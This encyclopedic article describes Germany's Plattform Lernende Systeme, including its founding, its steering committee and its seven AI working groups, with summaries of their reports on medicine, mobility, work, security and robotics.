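# The seven working groups of Plattform Lernende Systeme, Germany's AI expert network at acatech

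## How the platform was founded and divided into seven groups, 2017 to 2018

Plattform Lernende Systeme ("platform for learning systems") is a German network of about 200 experts on artificial intelligence. The federal research ministry founded it in 2017, and its office is at acatech, the German Academy of Science and Engineering. *Selbstverständnis und Ziele der Plattform*, the network's statement of purpose, defines learning systems as machines, robots and programs that use data to carry out an abstractly described task without a programmer specifying every step. The experts are volunteers from universities, companies and civil society. Their seven working groups discuss what AI could do in fields such as medicine or transport, what the obstacles are, and how government and industry should address them.

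### From an expert forum to a platform

The Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF), renamed the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR) in 2025, announced the platform in May 2017. The trade news service Auto-Medienportal reported the announcement on 16 May in *Autonomes Fahren* (2017). The idea came from the High-Tech Forum, an older body that advised the federal government on innovation policy. One of its expert forums had drawn up recommendations on autonomous systems for areas including factories, road and rail transport and smart homes. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *BMBF launches Platform for Learning Systems*, the High-Tech Forum gave its recommendations to the government on the same day that the platform's steering committee first met.

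The expert forum on autonomous systems and acatech together proposed the platform, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's May 2018 flyer *Künstliche Intelligenz zum Wohl der Gesellschaft gestalten* (2018). The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) repeated this in *Zur Forschungsförderung Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)* (2018), but relied on the platform's own website. Plattform Lernende Systeme's progress report *KI verantwortlich gestalten* (2025) mentions only acatech, though nothing in it contradicts the earlier account.

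Johanna Wanka, the research minister at the time, thought Germany had strong AI research but made too little use of it. Her ministry pointed to the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), which it described as the largest AI institute in the world, and to autonomous vehicle patents, where German companies held 1,596 of 2,309. The ministry already had a model for bringing researchers and firms together in Plattform Industrie 4.0, a body for digitally networked manufacturing, and presented the new platform as the second of its kind.

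The steering committee published a mission statement in April 2018, and the May flyer lists seven aims. Some concern society: the platform wants to shape learning systems for a good and just life together, strengthen people's skills in developing and handling them, and encourage public debate. Others are closer to industrial policy, such as starting research partnerships and making Germany a leading supplier of the technology. The platform also wants to develop scenarios for the use of learning systems and gather different viewpoints as an "independent broker". Since the ministry appoints the steering committee and the minister co-chairs it, "independent" probably means independent of any one company or discipline, not of government. The platform's 2022 progress report, *Mit KI zu Innovation und nachhaltigem Wachstum*, narrows the industrial aim to making Germany a leading provider of "trustworthy"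 AI.

A search of official sources found neither the amount nor the duration of the platform's funding. The money presumably comes from the ministry, since the platform describes itself as a ministry project. The parliamentary research service's paper lists budgets and end dates for other AI measures of the time, including about 30 million euros for a framework contract with DFKI from 2018 to 2022, but it only describes the platform. The ministry had told the service that it could not provide complete figures on AI research funding because its records do not label projects that way. The government's answers to parliamentary questions on AI spending may still contain a figure for the platform.

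### Committee, office and volunteers

The steering committee (Lenkungskreis), the top of the platform's three layers, decides on strategy and topics. The ministry appoints its members, and half of the first ten came from companies. Wanka, acatech's president Dieter Spath, Reimund Neugebauer of the Fraunhofer research organisation, Wolfgang Wahlster of DFKI and Ralf Klinkenberg of the software firm RapidMiner were members from the start. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Innovation boost through artificial intelligence* records that the heads of Infineon, Continental and Accenture's German company joined in autumn 2017, together with Hanna Köpcke, founder of Webdata Solutions, and Holger Hanselka, president of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). Five of the ten are still among the thirteen people listed on Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Steering committee* page: Wahlster, Klinkenberg,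 Köpcke, Hanselka (now at Fraunhofer) and Frank Riemensperger, formerly of Accenture.

Large firms tend to keep their seats when their representatives leave. When Tanja Rückert moved from SAP to Bosch in 2018, SAP replaced her with a board member, Bernd Leukert, and Rückert stayed on to represent Bosch.

The research minister and the president of acatech co-chair the committee, so its leadership changes whenever the ministry or the academy gets a new head. At least six pairs have held the post, and the table lists those on record.

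| For the ministry | For acatech | Documented period |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna Wanka | Dieter Spath | May 2017 to early 2018 |
| Anja Karliczek | Dieter Spath | in May 2018 |
| Anja Karliczek | Karl-Heinz Streibich | by October 2018, still in November 2020 |
| Bettina Stark-Watzinger | Reinhard Ploss | until January 2023 |
| Bettina Stark-Watzinger | Jan Wörner | from January 2023 |
| Dorothee Bär | Claudia Eckert | by 2025, and current |

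Wanka was still minister on 19 February 2018, when she opened the year of science events described in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Working life of the future* (2018). The May flyer lists Karliczek in her place, with Spath still beside her. Streibich had replaced Spath by the committee's fourth meeting, on 30 October, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme, which also reported the change at SAP. He and Karliczek still led the committee when it published a position paper on AI and resilience during the pandemic, announced in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Zukunftsfähig mit KI* (2020). Ploss had sat on the committee since 2017 as chief executive of Infineon before he became co-chair for acatech. Cem Özdemir was research minister between Stark-Watzinger and Bär, from November 2024 to May 2025, so he presumably co-chaired the committee in those months. The month in which Eckert succeeded Wörner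 is unclear.

The committee has met roughly twice a year since 2017. Plattform Lernende Systeme counts the meeting with Bär on the government's Hightech Agenda as the sixteenth. The managing office (Geschäftsstelle) at acatech, with staff in Munich and Berlin, handles day-to-day work. It coordinates the working groups, publishes the results, organises events and answers outside enquiries. Johannes Winter was the office's contact in 2018; Thomas Schmidt runs it now.

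Most groups have a scientific officer at the office, and some officers look after more than one group. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Managing Office* page lists Maximilian Hösl as responsible for both the first and seventh groups, while two people share the third. It lists nobody for the second and fourth groups, which both had an officer in 2025, so either the posts are vacant or a colleague has taken them on. Thomas Steiner, who looks after the health group, is also responsible for topics that concern all the groups.

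The experts are the third layer. Ministers have thanked them for their voluntary work in successive progress reports, beginning with Karliczek in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Designing Artificial Intelligence for the benefit of society* (2020). The office and its staff make it practical for some 200 people with other jobs to produce joint work.

### Four cross-cutting groups

The working groups (WG; in German Arbeitsgruppe, or AG) were due to start in October 2017. According to acatech's *Lernende Systeme*, four of them cover technological, economic and social questions that arise with every learning system, and the other three each cover one field of use. The heads of the groups presented the first topics in Berlin on 8 January 2018, and Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Designing AI* summarises these presentations group by group.

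WG 1, Technologische Wegbereiter und Data Science (Technological Enablers and Data Science), is the most technical group. It deals with machine learning and data science. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *WG 1* page uses "data science" to mean the whole path from collecting and cleaning data to storing and applying the trained models. According to the flyer, the group asks what will make learning systems possible in future and which skills that will take. It began by listing the strengths and weaknesses of German AI research to find out what training and research needed. It also planned to contribute to the Stanford AI Index, a regular collection of data on the state of AI. The group is also supposed to supply the other six with ideas.

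WG 2, Arbeit/Qualifikation, Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion (Future of Work and Human-Machine Interaction), dealt with work. The platform expected learning systems to reach every kind of job, from production to the caring professions. The group asked how to make sure that people benefit and what new demands employees would face. By 2022 it had a longer list, with separate questions on jobs and on machines. One question about machines was how to divide roles between a person and a machine so that the person keeps control over their own work.

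WG 3, IT-Sicherheit, Privacy, Recht und Ethik (IT Security, Privacy, Legal and Ethical Framework), had the widest remit. It covered the engineering problem of making learning systems reliable and resistant to attack, and the legal questions of who is liable when a system causes damage and what it may do with personal data. The flyer also includes the moral question of what it means for people to hand control to machines. The group took on non-discrimination as well. Its two heads divided the field between them from early on. In the videos on Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Media Center* page, Jörn Müller-Quade speaks about IT security and Eric Hilgendorf about law and ethics. The group later split into two subgroups along the same line.

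The fourth group, Geschäftsmodellinnovationen (Business Model Innovations), looked at how companies make money from learning systems. The reasoning was that such systems turn growing amounts of data into knowledge that firms can sell as products and services, for instance over digital platforms where companies of all sizes work together. The flyer has no explicit question for this group. In January 2018 its heads wanted to analyse new forms of value creation and new relations between businesses and their customers. A more practical question from its 2024 and 2025 programme is how a company can introduce AI so that everyone involved benefits.

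### Three fields of application

The three application groups closely follow the ministry's launch announcement. In May 2017 the ministry expected practical uses in mobility, in health care (including medical technology and nursing), in vehicles and robots for places hostile to life, and in IT security. Each of the first three areas got its own group, and IT security went to WG 3. The expert forum had also worked on factories, but they got no group, probably because Plattform Industrie 4.0 already covered them.

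WG 5, Mobilität und intelligente Verkehrssysteme (Mobility and Intelligent Transport Systems), covers increasingly automated and networked transport on land, on water and in the air. The hope was for fewer accidents and smoother traffic. In 2018 the group asked which technical solutions and infrastructure were suitable, and which safety and legal problems needed solving first.

WG 6, Gesundheit, Medizintechnik, Pflege (Health Care, Medical Technology, Care), started from patient data. Linking these data intelligently could advance medical research, diagnosis and prevention. Robots could assist surgeons, and other systems could relieve nursing staff and help people in need of care live more independently. All this depended on patients accepting the technology and on their data being safe. The flyer contains no question for this group either, but by 2024 and 2025 the group was asking how AI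 innovations can get from development into patient care.

WG 7, Lebensfeindliche Umgebungen (Hostile-to-Life Environments), dealt with learning systems that were to take over work in space, in the deep sea or on contaminated ground that is dangerous, harmful or unreasonable for people. The group examined what requirements the technology must meet in such places and how transparent its workings have to be. When the group presented its first report, Hanselka explained the choice of subject by saying that AI could help in disaster control, at sea and in dismantling nuclear power plants, as quoted in Fraunhofer IOSB's *Protect emergency services*.

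That report, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Lernende Systeme in lebensfeindlichen Umgebungen*, sorts hostile environments by the danger to people. In some, the danger grows with the length of the stay, as with radiation or extreme noise. People can enter others, such as space or very deep water, only in special protective equipment. In the most dangerous, the risk is unacceptable even with such equipment, for example where a building may collapse or explode. War zones also belong to this last type, but the group considered only civilian uses. It also suggested building location limits into civilian systems to keep them out of war zones.

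The groups' topics overlapped from the start. Data protection belonged to WG 3 but mattered just as much to WG 6, and WG 5 had legal questions of its own. The group heads noticed the overlaps at their first meeting and wanted to deal with them mainly by writing joint application scenarios, which are fictitious but concrete stories of AI in use.

### The first co-chairs

Thirteen people led the groups at the January 2018 meeting, two for each group except WG 6, where Klemens Budde was the only head named.

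| Group | First co-chairs | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1, technology and data science | Katharina Morik | TU Dortmund University |
| | Volker Markl | Technische Universität Berlin |
| WG 2, work and human-machine interaction | Elisabeth André | University of Augsburg |
| | Wilhelm Bauer | Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering (IAO), Stuttgart |
| WG 3, security, privacy, law and ethics | Jörn Müller-Quade | KIT and the FZI research centre, Karlsruhe |
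| | Eric Hilgendorf | not stated; probably University of Würzburg |
| WG 4, business models | Susanne Boll-Westermann | University of Oldenburg and the OFFIS institute |
| | Uwe Riss | not stated |
| WG 5, mobility | Christoph Peylo | Robert Bosch GmbH |
| | Tobias Hesse | German Aerospace Center (DLR) |
| WG 6, health | Klemens Budde | Charité university hospital, Berlin |
| WG 7, hostile-to-life environments | Jürgen Beyerer | KIT and Fraunhofer IOSB, Karlsruhe |
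| | Frank Kirchner | DFKI and University of Bremen |

The affiliations in the table are slightly less certain than the names because the January announcement gives none. Most come from later documents, chiefly the 2022 progress report, so a few people may have had another post in 2018. Morik's affiliation is confirmed for that year because SFB 876, a research centre at her university, reported her appointment in February in *Katharina Morik among the leaders of Germany's "Platform Learning Systems"* (2018). *Setting the course for the AI roadmap*, published by DIN, the German standards institute, includes Peylo's employer in a list of experts. The evidence for Hilgendorf is indirect. The University of Würzburg's law faculty hosts copies of the platform's flyer and its statement of purpose, which suggests that he taught there.

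Most of the group heads were researchers. Of the eleven whose employers are on record, ten worked at universities, research institutes or a university hospital, and only Peylo worked for a company. Even if Riss also came from industry, the balance was lopsided for a platform meant to bring research and business together. On the steering committee, by contrast, companies held half the seats.

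## How the groups turned discussion into reports, 2018 to 2022

The first group paper on record, WG 3's study of AI and IT security, came out in April 2019, a year and a half after the planned start. By the end of November 2020, the seven groups had published about 25 papers and scenarios. Plattform Lernende Systeme summarises them group by group in its 2020 progress report.

### From an everyday scene to a recommendation

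Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Working Groups* page describes how the groups work. A group picks an everyday situation in which a learning system could help and works out who would benefit. It then looks for technical, legal or ethical obstacles. The groups regularly share their findings. Finally, a group agrees on a joint position and publishes recommendations or a roadmap, for instance on research, technical development or law.

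The everyday situation often becomes an application scenario. WG 2 wrote one about a digital "information butler" that helps office staff with their daily tasks, and another about factory workers who teach a robot new skills. Seven scenarios had appeared by November 2020. The group heads had planned joint ones, but a single group wrote each scenario and others borrowed it. WG 4 and WG 5, for example, used WG 5's travel and delivery scenarios as the basis for a joint paper on business models. In December 2020 three groups were preparing a joint scenario on the care of stroke patients.

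The managing office had the equivalent of seven full-time staff. The group heads met for a workshop on their main topics in February 2020. The groups also worked to event deadlines. WG 6, for instance, published its first report for the platform's 2019 annual conference.

It is unclear how the groups settled disagreements. They presumably had some, since WG 2 alone included people from the trade unions IG Metall and ver.di as well as from BMW and the robot maker KUKA.

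### Authors and editors

Three health publications list who was responsible for the text. WG 6 credited its first report, from June 2019, to the whole group: two co-chairs and 15 members, with three supporters. The white paper on secure AI in medicine has eight named authors from two groups, and the report on a meeting with patient representatives has five, all from WG 6. White papers are usually identified by the name of one leading author, such as a group's co-chair.

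All three publications also name editors, all of whom worked at the managing office. Thomas Schmidt, then the office's deputy head, edited all three. The credits don't separate drafting from editing, so the office may have written more of the text than the word "editor" suggests, which would be unsurprising because the authors were volunteers.

None of the three records an outside review, so readers have to rely on the expertise of the members, some of whom worked for companies or authorities with a stake in the subject. But the groups sometimes consulted outsiders before publishing. In March 2020, WG 1 and WG 3 held a round table on certifying AI systems with people from research, industry and associations, and used the results in a paper the following month.

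### The cancer scenario

In May 2019, WG 6 published "With Artificial Intelligence against Cancer," a story set in 2024, and included a longer version in its report *Lernende Systeme im Gesundheitswesen*.

Anton Merk is 65, has the chronic lung disease COPD and used to smoke. At his first appointment with a new family doctor, she opens his electronic patient record, and an AI assistance system suggests a check-up with a lung specialist. The specialist takes a low-dose CT scan and analyses it with the system's help. Further tests at a lung clinic, including a tissue sample, show lung cancer that has not spread. The system recommends surgery, and so does the tumour board, where specialists from several fields choose the treatment together. During the operation, an AI navigation system assists the surgeons.

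The system then predicts how well each chemotherapy would work, using medical guidelines, the genetics of the tumour and patient data from around the world. Merk and his specialist choose the one that Merk should tolerate best and that still has a very good long-term outlook, even if another is predicted to give longer survival without a tumour. Merk then donates his anonymised data to research, where tumours like his are underrepresented.

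After each scene, the group compared medicine in 2019 with what it expected for 2024. Germany had no systematic screening for lung cancer in 2019, so doctors mostly found early tumours by chance. Only about one patient in five survived five years after diagnosis. CT screening was expensive and produced too many false alarms, and the group hoped AI would make it worthwhile by picking out people at high risk. The group also expected the system to give doctors understandable reasons for its suggestions. That was optimistic, because Plattform Lernende Systeme wrote elsewhere in the report that the workings of deep neural networks are hard to follow.

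Many of WG 6's recommendations concerned data. The group wanted a representative and controlled health database, perhaps run by a national centre. German and European researchers and companies would have equal access to it, so that no single firm could gain a monopoly. The group also asked for an approval process suited to products that change as they learn, and clear liability rules for medical staff.

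### Looking for weak points in Mr Merk's treatment

Six members of WG 3 and two of WG 6 then went through the story again to see where it could go wrong. They published the result, Müller-Quade's *Sichere KI-Systeme für die Medizin*, in April 2020. One of the eight worked for the Federal Office for Information Security, and others worked for Infineon and Deutsche Telekom.

They began by identifying every point at which someone enters, reads, stores, transmits or processes Merk's data. They found that the story needed four AI systems, one each for the patient record, the CT images, the operation and the choice of drugs. They then defined each party's rights. Merk may read all his data and control who else sees them. His health insurer provides the record but can't read it, because it has a financial interest in the contents. Drug companies and universities receive only aggregated data.

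Training data can be flawed by accident, for example if it comes mostly from white patients but doctors use the system to treat others. Someone with access could also falsify the data so that the system recommends the most expensive drug or confirms a research group's results. Müller-Quade and his co-authors described how bad data could affect Merk's treatment, from needless check-ups to the wrong operation or too high a dose.

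They suggested comparing the number of new cases in the system with the known number of cases of the disease, which could reveal that a hospital had stopped supplying data. This comparison wouldn't catch false entries if the total number was right. They therefore also wanted documented data selection, uploads only by authorised people, and a yearly spot check of the system's recommendations by independent experts. After two checks without problems, the checks could become less frequent.

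Attackers may also target the trained model. With well-chosen queries, they can reconstruct some of the training data or find out whether it included a particular patient's data, and they may even be able to copy the model. In 2020 the authors knew of no effective protection against copying, but suggested controlling access and monitoring queries to reduce the risk.

They also wanted to exclude "unsupervised" learning from medicine for the time being. They used the word both for learning from data without given answers, its meaning in machine learning, and for products that keep learning in use without human oversight. This continued learning makes a product drift away from the version regulators approved.

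Another problem was how to combine data from many hospitals, which a system needs in order to learn about rare cases, without violating patients' privacy. The authors compared several techniques:

- Secure multi-party computation lets hospitals calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. The authors considered it promising but too costly for most uses.
- Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with data that stay encrypted. Practical use seemed a long way off.
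- A trusted execution environment is a sealed area on a chip or server in which programs run without anyone being able to see the data. It was much more efficient, but users had to trust the manufacturer or operator.
- The model can also travel from hospital to hospital and learn from the data on site. The risk was that it might carry traces of personal data with it.

They thought the best solution was probably to combine the last two, sending the model in encrypted form from one sealed area to the next.

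Some errors can occur without an attack. If a CT scan shows lung cancer, the system in the story would recommend an MRI scan to look for further tumours. This is right for most patients, but large tattoos with certain pigments can cause burns in an MRI scanner. If the system's data contain nothing about tattoos, it will recommend the scan to these patients every time. Partly because of such errors, the authors insisted that doctors treat the system's advice as one opinion among several and make the final decision themselves.

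### The rules they proposed

The English summary, Müller-Quade's *Secure and safe AI Systems in Medicine*, lists eleven proposals. Several of them would put the systems under independent control. Neutral institutions appointed by the state would manage the systems and their data, but would not be allowed to add or change data themselves. A committee of experts, ideally at the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices, would regularly review systems already in use. Manufacturers would have a legal duty to repair defects such as security gaps. The full paper goes further and would let the neutral institutions ban a faulty system immediately. A new version would then have to go through the whole approval process again.

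Under other proposals, health insurers would keep lists of lost cards and block them. A reduced emergency mode would keep the most important functions running if, for example, a patient forgot the PIN or a doctor left the professional ID card at home. Data would have to stay in the European Union.

In Plattform Lernende Systeme's press release *Patientendaten schützen, Diagnosen verbessern* (2020), Müller-Quade called data the "Achilles heel" of these systems. He still wanted the patient record to include more, such as allergies, diets and physiotherapy, and to involve more people than before. This would help prevention but also create more points of attack, so he wanted to limit what each person could access and for how long.

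The authors left open who should pay for the systems, how operators and medical staff should share liability, and how many errors society should accept in return for better medicine. They also couldn't test their proposals, because the system in the story was fictional.

### Patient representatives comment

WG 6 and DFKI held a round table with patient representatives on 2 October 2019, between the scenario and the security paper. Budde's *KI in der Medizin und Pflege aus der Perspektive Betroffener*, published a year later, lists 18 participants. Most came from patient organisations, including groups for people with cancer, kidney disease and dementia.

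The organisers used a four-step survey modelled on the Delphi method, which collects opinions over several rounds. Participants could send in ideas before the meeting, and the organisers sorted these into opportunities, risks and data protection. At the meeting, participants discussed and added to the ideas, then marked the most important with sticky dots. Afterwards they received the written results and commented on them, and the authors worked the comments into the report.

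More than half of the dots went to opportunities and wishes, most of all to access to one's own patient record. The rest went about equally to risks and data protection. The biggest worry was data misuse and cybercrime. The representatives also wanted patients to have a say in developing AI products, and access to independent legal advice on data protection.

Barbara Baysal, who represents lung cancer patients, commented on Merk's story scene by scene. She pointed out that a dentist has no need to see her lung results. She didn't want insurers to refuse to pay for a treatment just because an AI system had not recommended it. She also hoped that AI would take account of causes such as asbestos and dust, because doctors concentrated on smoking. In the version of the story printed with her comments, Merk's record mentions his work at a coal-fired power station instead of his smoking. This change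 fits her criticism, though the report gives no reason for it.

Not everyone was as positive as the dots suggest. In a statement in the report, Günter Hölling of a patients' network in North Rhine-Westphalia complained that the debate was more about economic opportunities than about the considerable risks. He wanted learning systems to give verifiable reasons for their recommendations, and he did not want robots to look or behave like people. Budde and his co-authors acknowledged that turnout was low and that the results may therefore give some individual opinions too much weight and miss other groups of patients.

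Patients could comment at the round table, but WG 6 members wrote the report. Hannelore Loskill of BAG Selbsthilfe, an umbrella organisation of self-help groups, was not on WG 6's list of members in June 2019 but had joined by December 2020. It is unknown whether the round table led to her appointment.

### Results from the other groups

The table lists the main publications up to November 2020, with the dates and English titles that Plattform Lernende Systeme uses. All four joint papers date from 2020, so the groups seem to have worked mostly on their own at first.

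| Group | Papers | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Machine Learning and Deep Learning (July 2019); From Data to AI (November 2020) | none |
| WG 2 | Work, Training, and Human-Machine Interaction (July 2019); Criteria for Human-Machine Interaction (June 2020); Introduction of AI Systems in Companies (November 2020) | Information butler; robotic tool (both July 2019) |
| WG 3 | AI and IT Security (April 2019); AI and Discrimination (July 2019); Ethics Briefing (October 2020) | none |
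| WG 4 | New Business Models using AI (October 2019) | none |
| WG 5 | On the Way to Intelligent Mobility (July 2019) | Carla's Journey (July 2019); Ordered? Delivered! (October 2019) |
| WG 6 | Self-Learning Systems in the Healthcare System (July 2019); patient round table (October 2020) | Against cancer (May 2019) |
| WG 7 | Self-Learning Systems in Hostile-to-Life Environments (June 2019) | Rescue missions; underwater vehicles (both May 2019) |
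| Joint | Certification (WG 1 and 3, April and November 2020); secure medicine (WG 3 and 6, April 2020); travel business models (WG 4 and 5, November 2020) | none |

WG 7 also worked from two scenarios. In one, learning systems support rescue workers at a fire in a chemical factory. In the other, autonomous underwater vehicles inspect and repair offshore installations. The group concluded in its June 2019 report that such systems could protect people and cost less than manned missions, but that researchers first had to solve several technical problems, including how a robot can learn from very little data in a situation that occurs only once. The group next planned a paper on autonomy. A robot that acts alone keeps people out of danger but raises harder legal and ethical questions, so the group wanted a robot's autonomy to be continuously adjustable during a mission.

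For its report of October 2019, WG 4 analysed companies' AI applications and business models and set out a vision of successful and ethical AI use in Germany in 2030. Its co-chair Susanne Boll-Westermann thought that smaller firms were not yet engaging enough with AI and needed to find out which of their products it could improve. By late 2020 the group was recommending alliances and shared platforms. For example, a large company could greatly reduce a small firm's development costs by supplying it with data in return for a share in the business. The group wanted to prevent small firms from becoming as interchangeable as some Amazon retailers or Uber drivers.

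WG 5's idea for a shared data platform came from a gap in the testing of automated cars, as some road situations are so rare that developers never encounter them. The group called these situations "corner cases" and wanted vehicles from the whole industry to learn from each other's experience of them, which it called "fleet learning". In December 2020 the group was still working out what functions the platform would need. The data platform was separate from an earlier proposal for a mobility platform that would combine different transport companies' services for travellers.

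WG 2's white paper of July 2019 covered changes in jobs and skills, and assistance systems for people in offices and factories. The group wanted developers to start from employees' needs. In November 2020 it added advice on introducing AI in companies. It said firms would need to change quickly as the technology developed, but still give employees the say that German co-determination law guarantees them.

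In *From Data to AI* (November 2020), WG 1 addressed data management, which it thought the AI debate often overlooked. A company must make its data accessible before a model can learn from them. According to the group's co-chair Volker Markl, much of the cost lies in preparing training data and managing the finished models. The group's 2019 paper had focused on research and called for more support for work on AI hardware and the fundamentals of machine learning.

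WG 3's *Ethics Briefing* of October 2020 was a voluntary guide for developers, providers, users and people affected by AI. It turned three values (self-determination, justice, and the protection of privacy and personality) into concrete criteria, with examples of good practice from companies. A later paper was to address which AI systems also needed legal regulation. The group planned to use a fictitious court case to test whether existing law could cope with learning systems.

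## New chairs and a new subject for the seventh group, 2022 to 2026

Five of the seven groups got new co-chairs in 2022, five years after the platform started. Only WG 2 (work) and WG 6 (health) kept theirs. In its 2022 progress report, the platform dates most of the handovers to the middle of the year. The news came out in September, when the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) published a notice, *Platform Lernende Systeme* (2022), on the 22nd.

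| Group | Left in 2022 | Joined in 2022 | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1, technology and data science | Katharina Morik, Volker Markl | Ute Schmid, Volker Tresp | nobody |
| WG 3, security, privacy, law and ethics | nobody | Detlef Houdeau, Frauke Rostalski | Jörn Müller-Quade, Jessica Heesen |
| WG 4, business models | Wolfgang Faisst | Corina Apachiţe | Susanne Boll (formerly Boll-Westermann) |
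| WG 5, mobility | Christoph Peylo | Claus Bahlmann | Tobias Hesse |
| WG 7, hostile-to-life environments | Frank Kirchner | Elsa Kirchner | Jürgen Beyerer |

Heesen and Faisst were not among the first co-chairs, so some chairs must have changed earlier too. Heesen, a media ethicist at the University of Tübingen, presumably replaced Eric Hilgendorf. She already led WG 3 when it published its *Ethics Briefing* in October 2020, according to acatech's *Develop and apply AI responsibly*. Faisst, a former SAP manager, probably succeeded Uwe Riss. The date of that change is unclear, and so is when Karsten Hiltawsky of the medical technology company Dräger joined Klemens Budde in leading WG 6.

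So many people probably changed at once because the platform's first funding period ended in mid-2022. Plattform Lernende Systeme wrote that Morik and Markl had handed over "for the new term" of the platform, which suggests that the ministry funds it for fixed periods. *New AG dual leadership at platform Lernende Systeme*, from fortiss, a research institute where Schmid is a fellow, places the new appointments under the steering committee's two chairs, so the committee probably chooses the heads. The managing office also got a new head at that time. Johannes Winter left for the AI research centre L3S in September, and his deputy Thomas Schmidt took over, at first as acting head.

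Most of the former heads stayed on as ordinary members. Peylo, of Bosch, is the exception, though WG 5 still has a member from the company.

The change of heads may have influenced WG 1's topics. Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, works on explainable AI, which aims to make a system's results understandable to people. In the 2022 progress report she called hybrid AI, which combines expert knowledge with learning from data, the next challenge for research. Both are among the four topics that Plattform Lernende Systeme lists for the group in 2024 and 2025, along with large language models and AI that runs on or near the user's device. But these were popular research topics anyway, so the group might have chosen them under Morik and Markl too.

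In WG 5, Bahlmann, who leads AI development at the rail company Siemens Mobility, replaced a manager from a car supplier. He expected AI to adapt train services to passengers' needs and speed up boarding.

At the end of 2022, four of the sixteen heads worked for companies, up from one, Peylo, in 2018. The four were Houdeau at Infineon, Apachiţe at Continental, Bahlmann at Siemens and Hiltawsky at Dräger. Tresp, a professor at LMU Munich, also had a research post at Siemens. Seven of the sixteen heads were women, up from three of thirteen in 2018.

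### From hostile places to learning robots

WG 7 replaced one of its heads, and in September 2022 it changed its subject from hostile environments to learning robots in general, under the name Lernfähige Robotiksysteme (Learning Robotic Systems).

In its 2022 progress report, Plattform Lernende Systeme says the group chose its new subject to take account of current developments in robotics. Advances in machine learning had made it possible to use robots among people and in changing surroundings, especially in combination with AI that draws on stored knowledge. The group wanted to study exoskeletons (wearable supports), mobile robots and robot arms, and how robots learn by imitation or from one another.

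The group may also have changed its subject because it had already covered the old one in some detail, with its 2019 report and later work on autonomy and misuse, and because its new co-chair, Elsa Kirchner, came from a different field. She is a professor of medical technology at the University of Duisburg-Essen and leads a health care team at DFKI's robotics centre in Bremen, which Frank Kirchner heads. DFKI's *Learning Systems Platform* dates her start to September 2022, the month the group changed its subject.

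The group's first questions were about technical requirements and transparency. Beyerer explained its later concerns in an interview, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *3 Questions for Jürgen Beyerer*. One was the lack of data, which the 2019 report had already raised. Another was long missions, because a system that keeps learning for months in the deep sea may change unpredictably, and nobody can go down to repair it.

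The third concern was how much to leave to the machine. Beyerer's rule was as much autonomy as possible and only as much human intervention as necessary. The system would constantly check whether it could still handle the task. If not, it would request human help, ranging from confirmation of a single decision to full remote control.

Beyerer also insisted that people must always be able to take control. This is hard to reconcile with his own examples. He pointed out that there may be no contact deep under water, and that signals from other planets arrive too late for anyone to react.

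Plattform Lernende Systeme's *WG 7* page has six key questions for the new subject:

- What benefits do learning robots have for business and society, for instance in medical technology, production, everyday life or hostile environments?
- How can they adapt to people's expectations and to complex surroundings?
- What business models could come out of this?
- What do researchers and developers need, and what does it take to use the robots in the physical world?
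- What challenges arise?
- How can people control what the robots learn, so that they remain safe and reliable?

The group kept the questions of control and of what the technology requires. It also kept hostile environments, but only as one example among several. Its programme for 2024 and 2025 lists space and underwater work alongside care, rehabilitation, farming, skilled trades and recycling. The group still has members from a fire service institute and a nuclear emergency service, so it could return to its old subject.

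The robots used to be meant to keep people out of danger, but their purpose is now much wider. By March 2025, Beyerer wanted learning robots to make up for the shortage of workers in an ageing population. On its *Learning Robotic Systems* page, Plattform Lernende Systeme adds pandemics, international tensions and climate change to the problems they could help with. That is a lot to expect of them, and the platform doesn't explain there how, for example, they would help with climate change.

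The technical problem also differs, because a robot in a collapsed building works where people can't go, whereas one in a nursing home works right beside them. In an interview for the platform's 2025 progress report, Beyerer said people could teach such a robot by showing it a movement, guiding it by touch, instructing it in words and gestures, or rating what it has done. Teaching robots this way eases the shortage of data but makes physical safety more urgent. Beyerer suggested light, slow limbs, soft materials and limits on force, so that a collision does little harm. He also thought it would help if robots could recognise people's emotions and predict their actions.

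The new list of key questions adds business models. It leaves out several older concerns, including transparency, long missions without contact, what a robot should do in a legal or moral dilemma, and misuse. The group had studied misuse with members of other groups shortly before the change, using the example of civilian drones turned into weapons. It could still have discussed all of these topics under "challenges", and trust in robots returned as a topic in the 2024 and 2025 programme.

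### WG 4's longer name

WG 4, formerly Business Model Innovations, is now called Innovation, Geschäftsmodelle und -prozesse (Innovation, Business Models and Processes). The 2022 progress report, which acatech's *With AI to sustainable growth* (2022) dates to 13 December, still uses the old name. The name changed before the next report in autumn 2025, and the platform gives no reason for the change.

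The new name probably describes work the group was already doing. In 2022 it was looking at how companies could improve existing processes with AI, and it planned to study quality control and more sustainable production. One of its key questions at the time covered both new business models and better business processes, for start-ups, medium-sized firms and large corporations. The English version of this question on Plattform Lernende Systeme's *WG 4* page covers only business models, although the page uses the new name. The translation may be older than the name.

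In its questions for 2024 and 2025, the group looked beyond single companies. It asked how AI could help run widely branched power grids and avoid bottlenecks, and what financial incentives health insurance would have to offer for companies to invest in medical AI. These topics fit under "innovation" but not under "business models" alone.

### Two groups within WG 3

WG 3 has two subgroups, one for IT security and privacy and one for law and ethics. Each has its own members and pair of co-chairs, although a few people belong to both. The split may date from 2022, when Houdeau joined Müller-Quade as co-chair of the first subgroup and Rostalski, a professor of criminal law in Cologne, joined Heesen as co-chair of the second.

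Plattform Lernende Systeme's *WG 3* page lists separate key questions for each subgroup. The security subgroup asks how AI can protect computer systems, what new threats arise when attackers use AI, and what happens when someone attacks an AI system. It also wants to make the use of personal data more flexible without giving up "informational self-determination", a person's right to decide what others do with their data. The law and ethics subgroup deals with liability, criminal responsibility, discrimination and people's autonomy, and with how society can take part in introducing learning systems.

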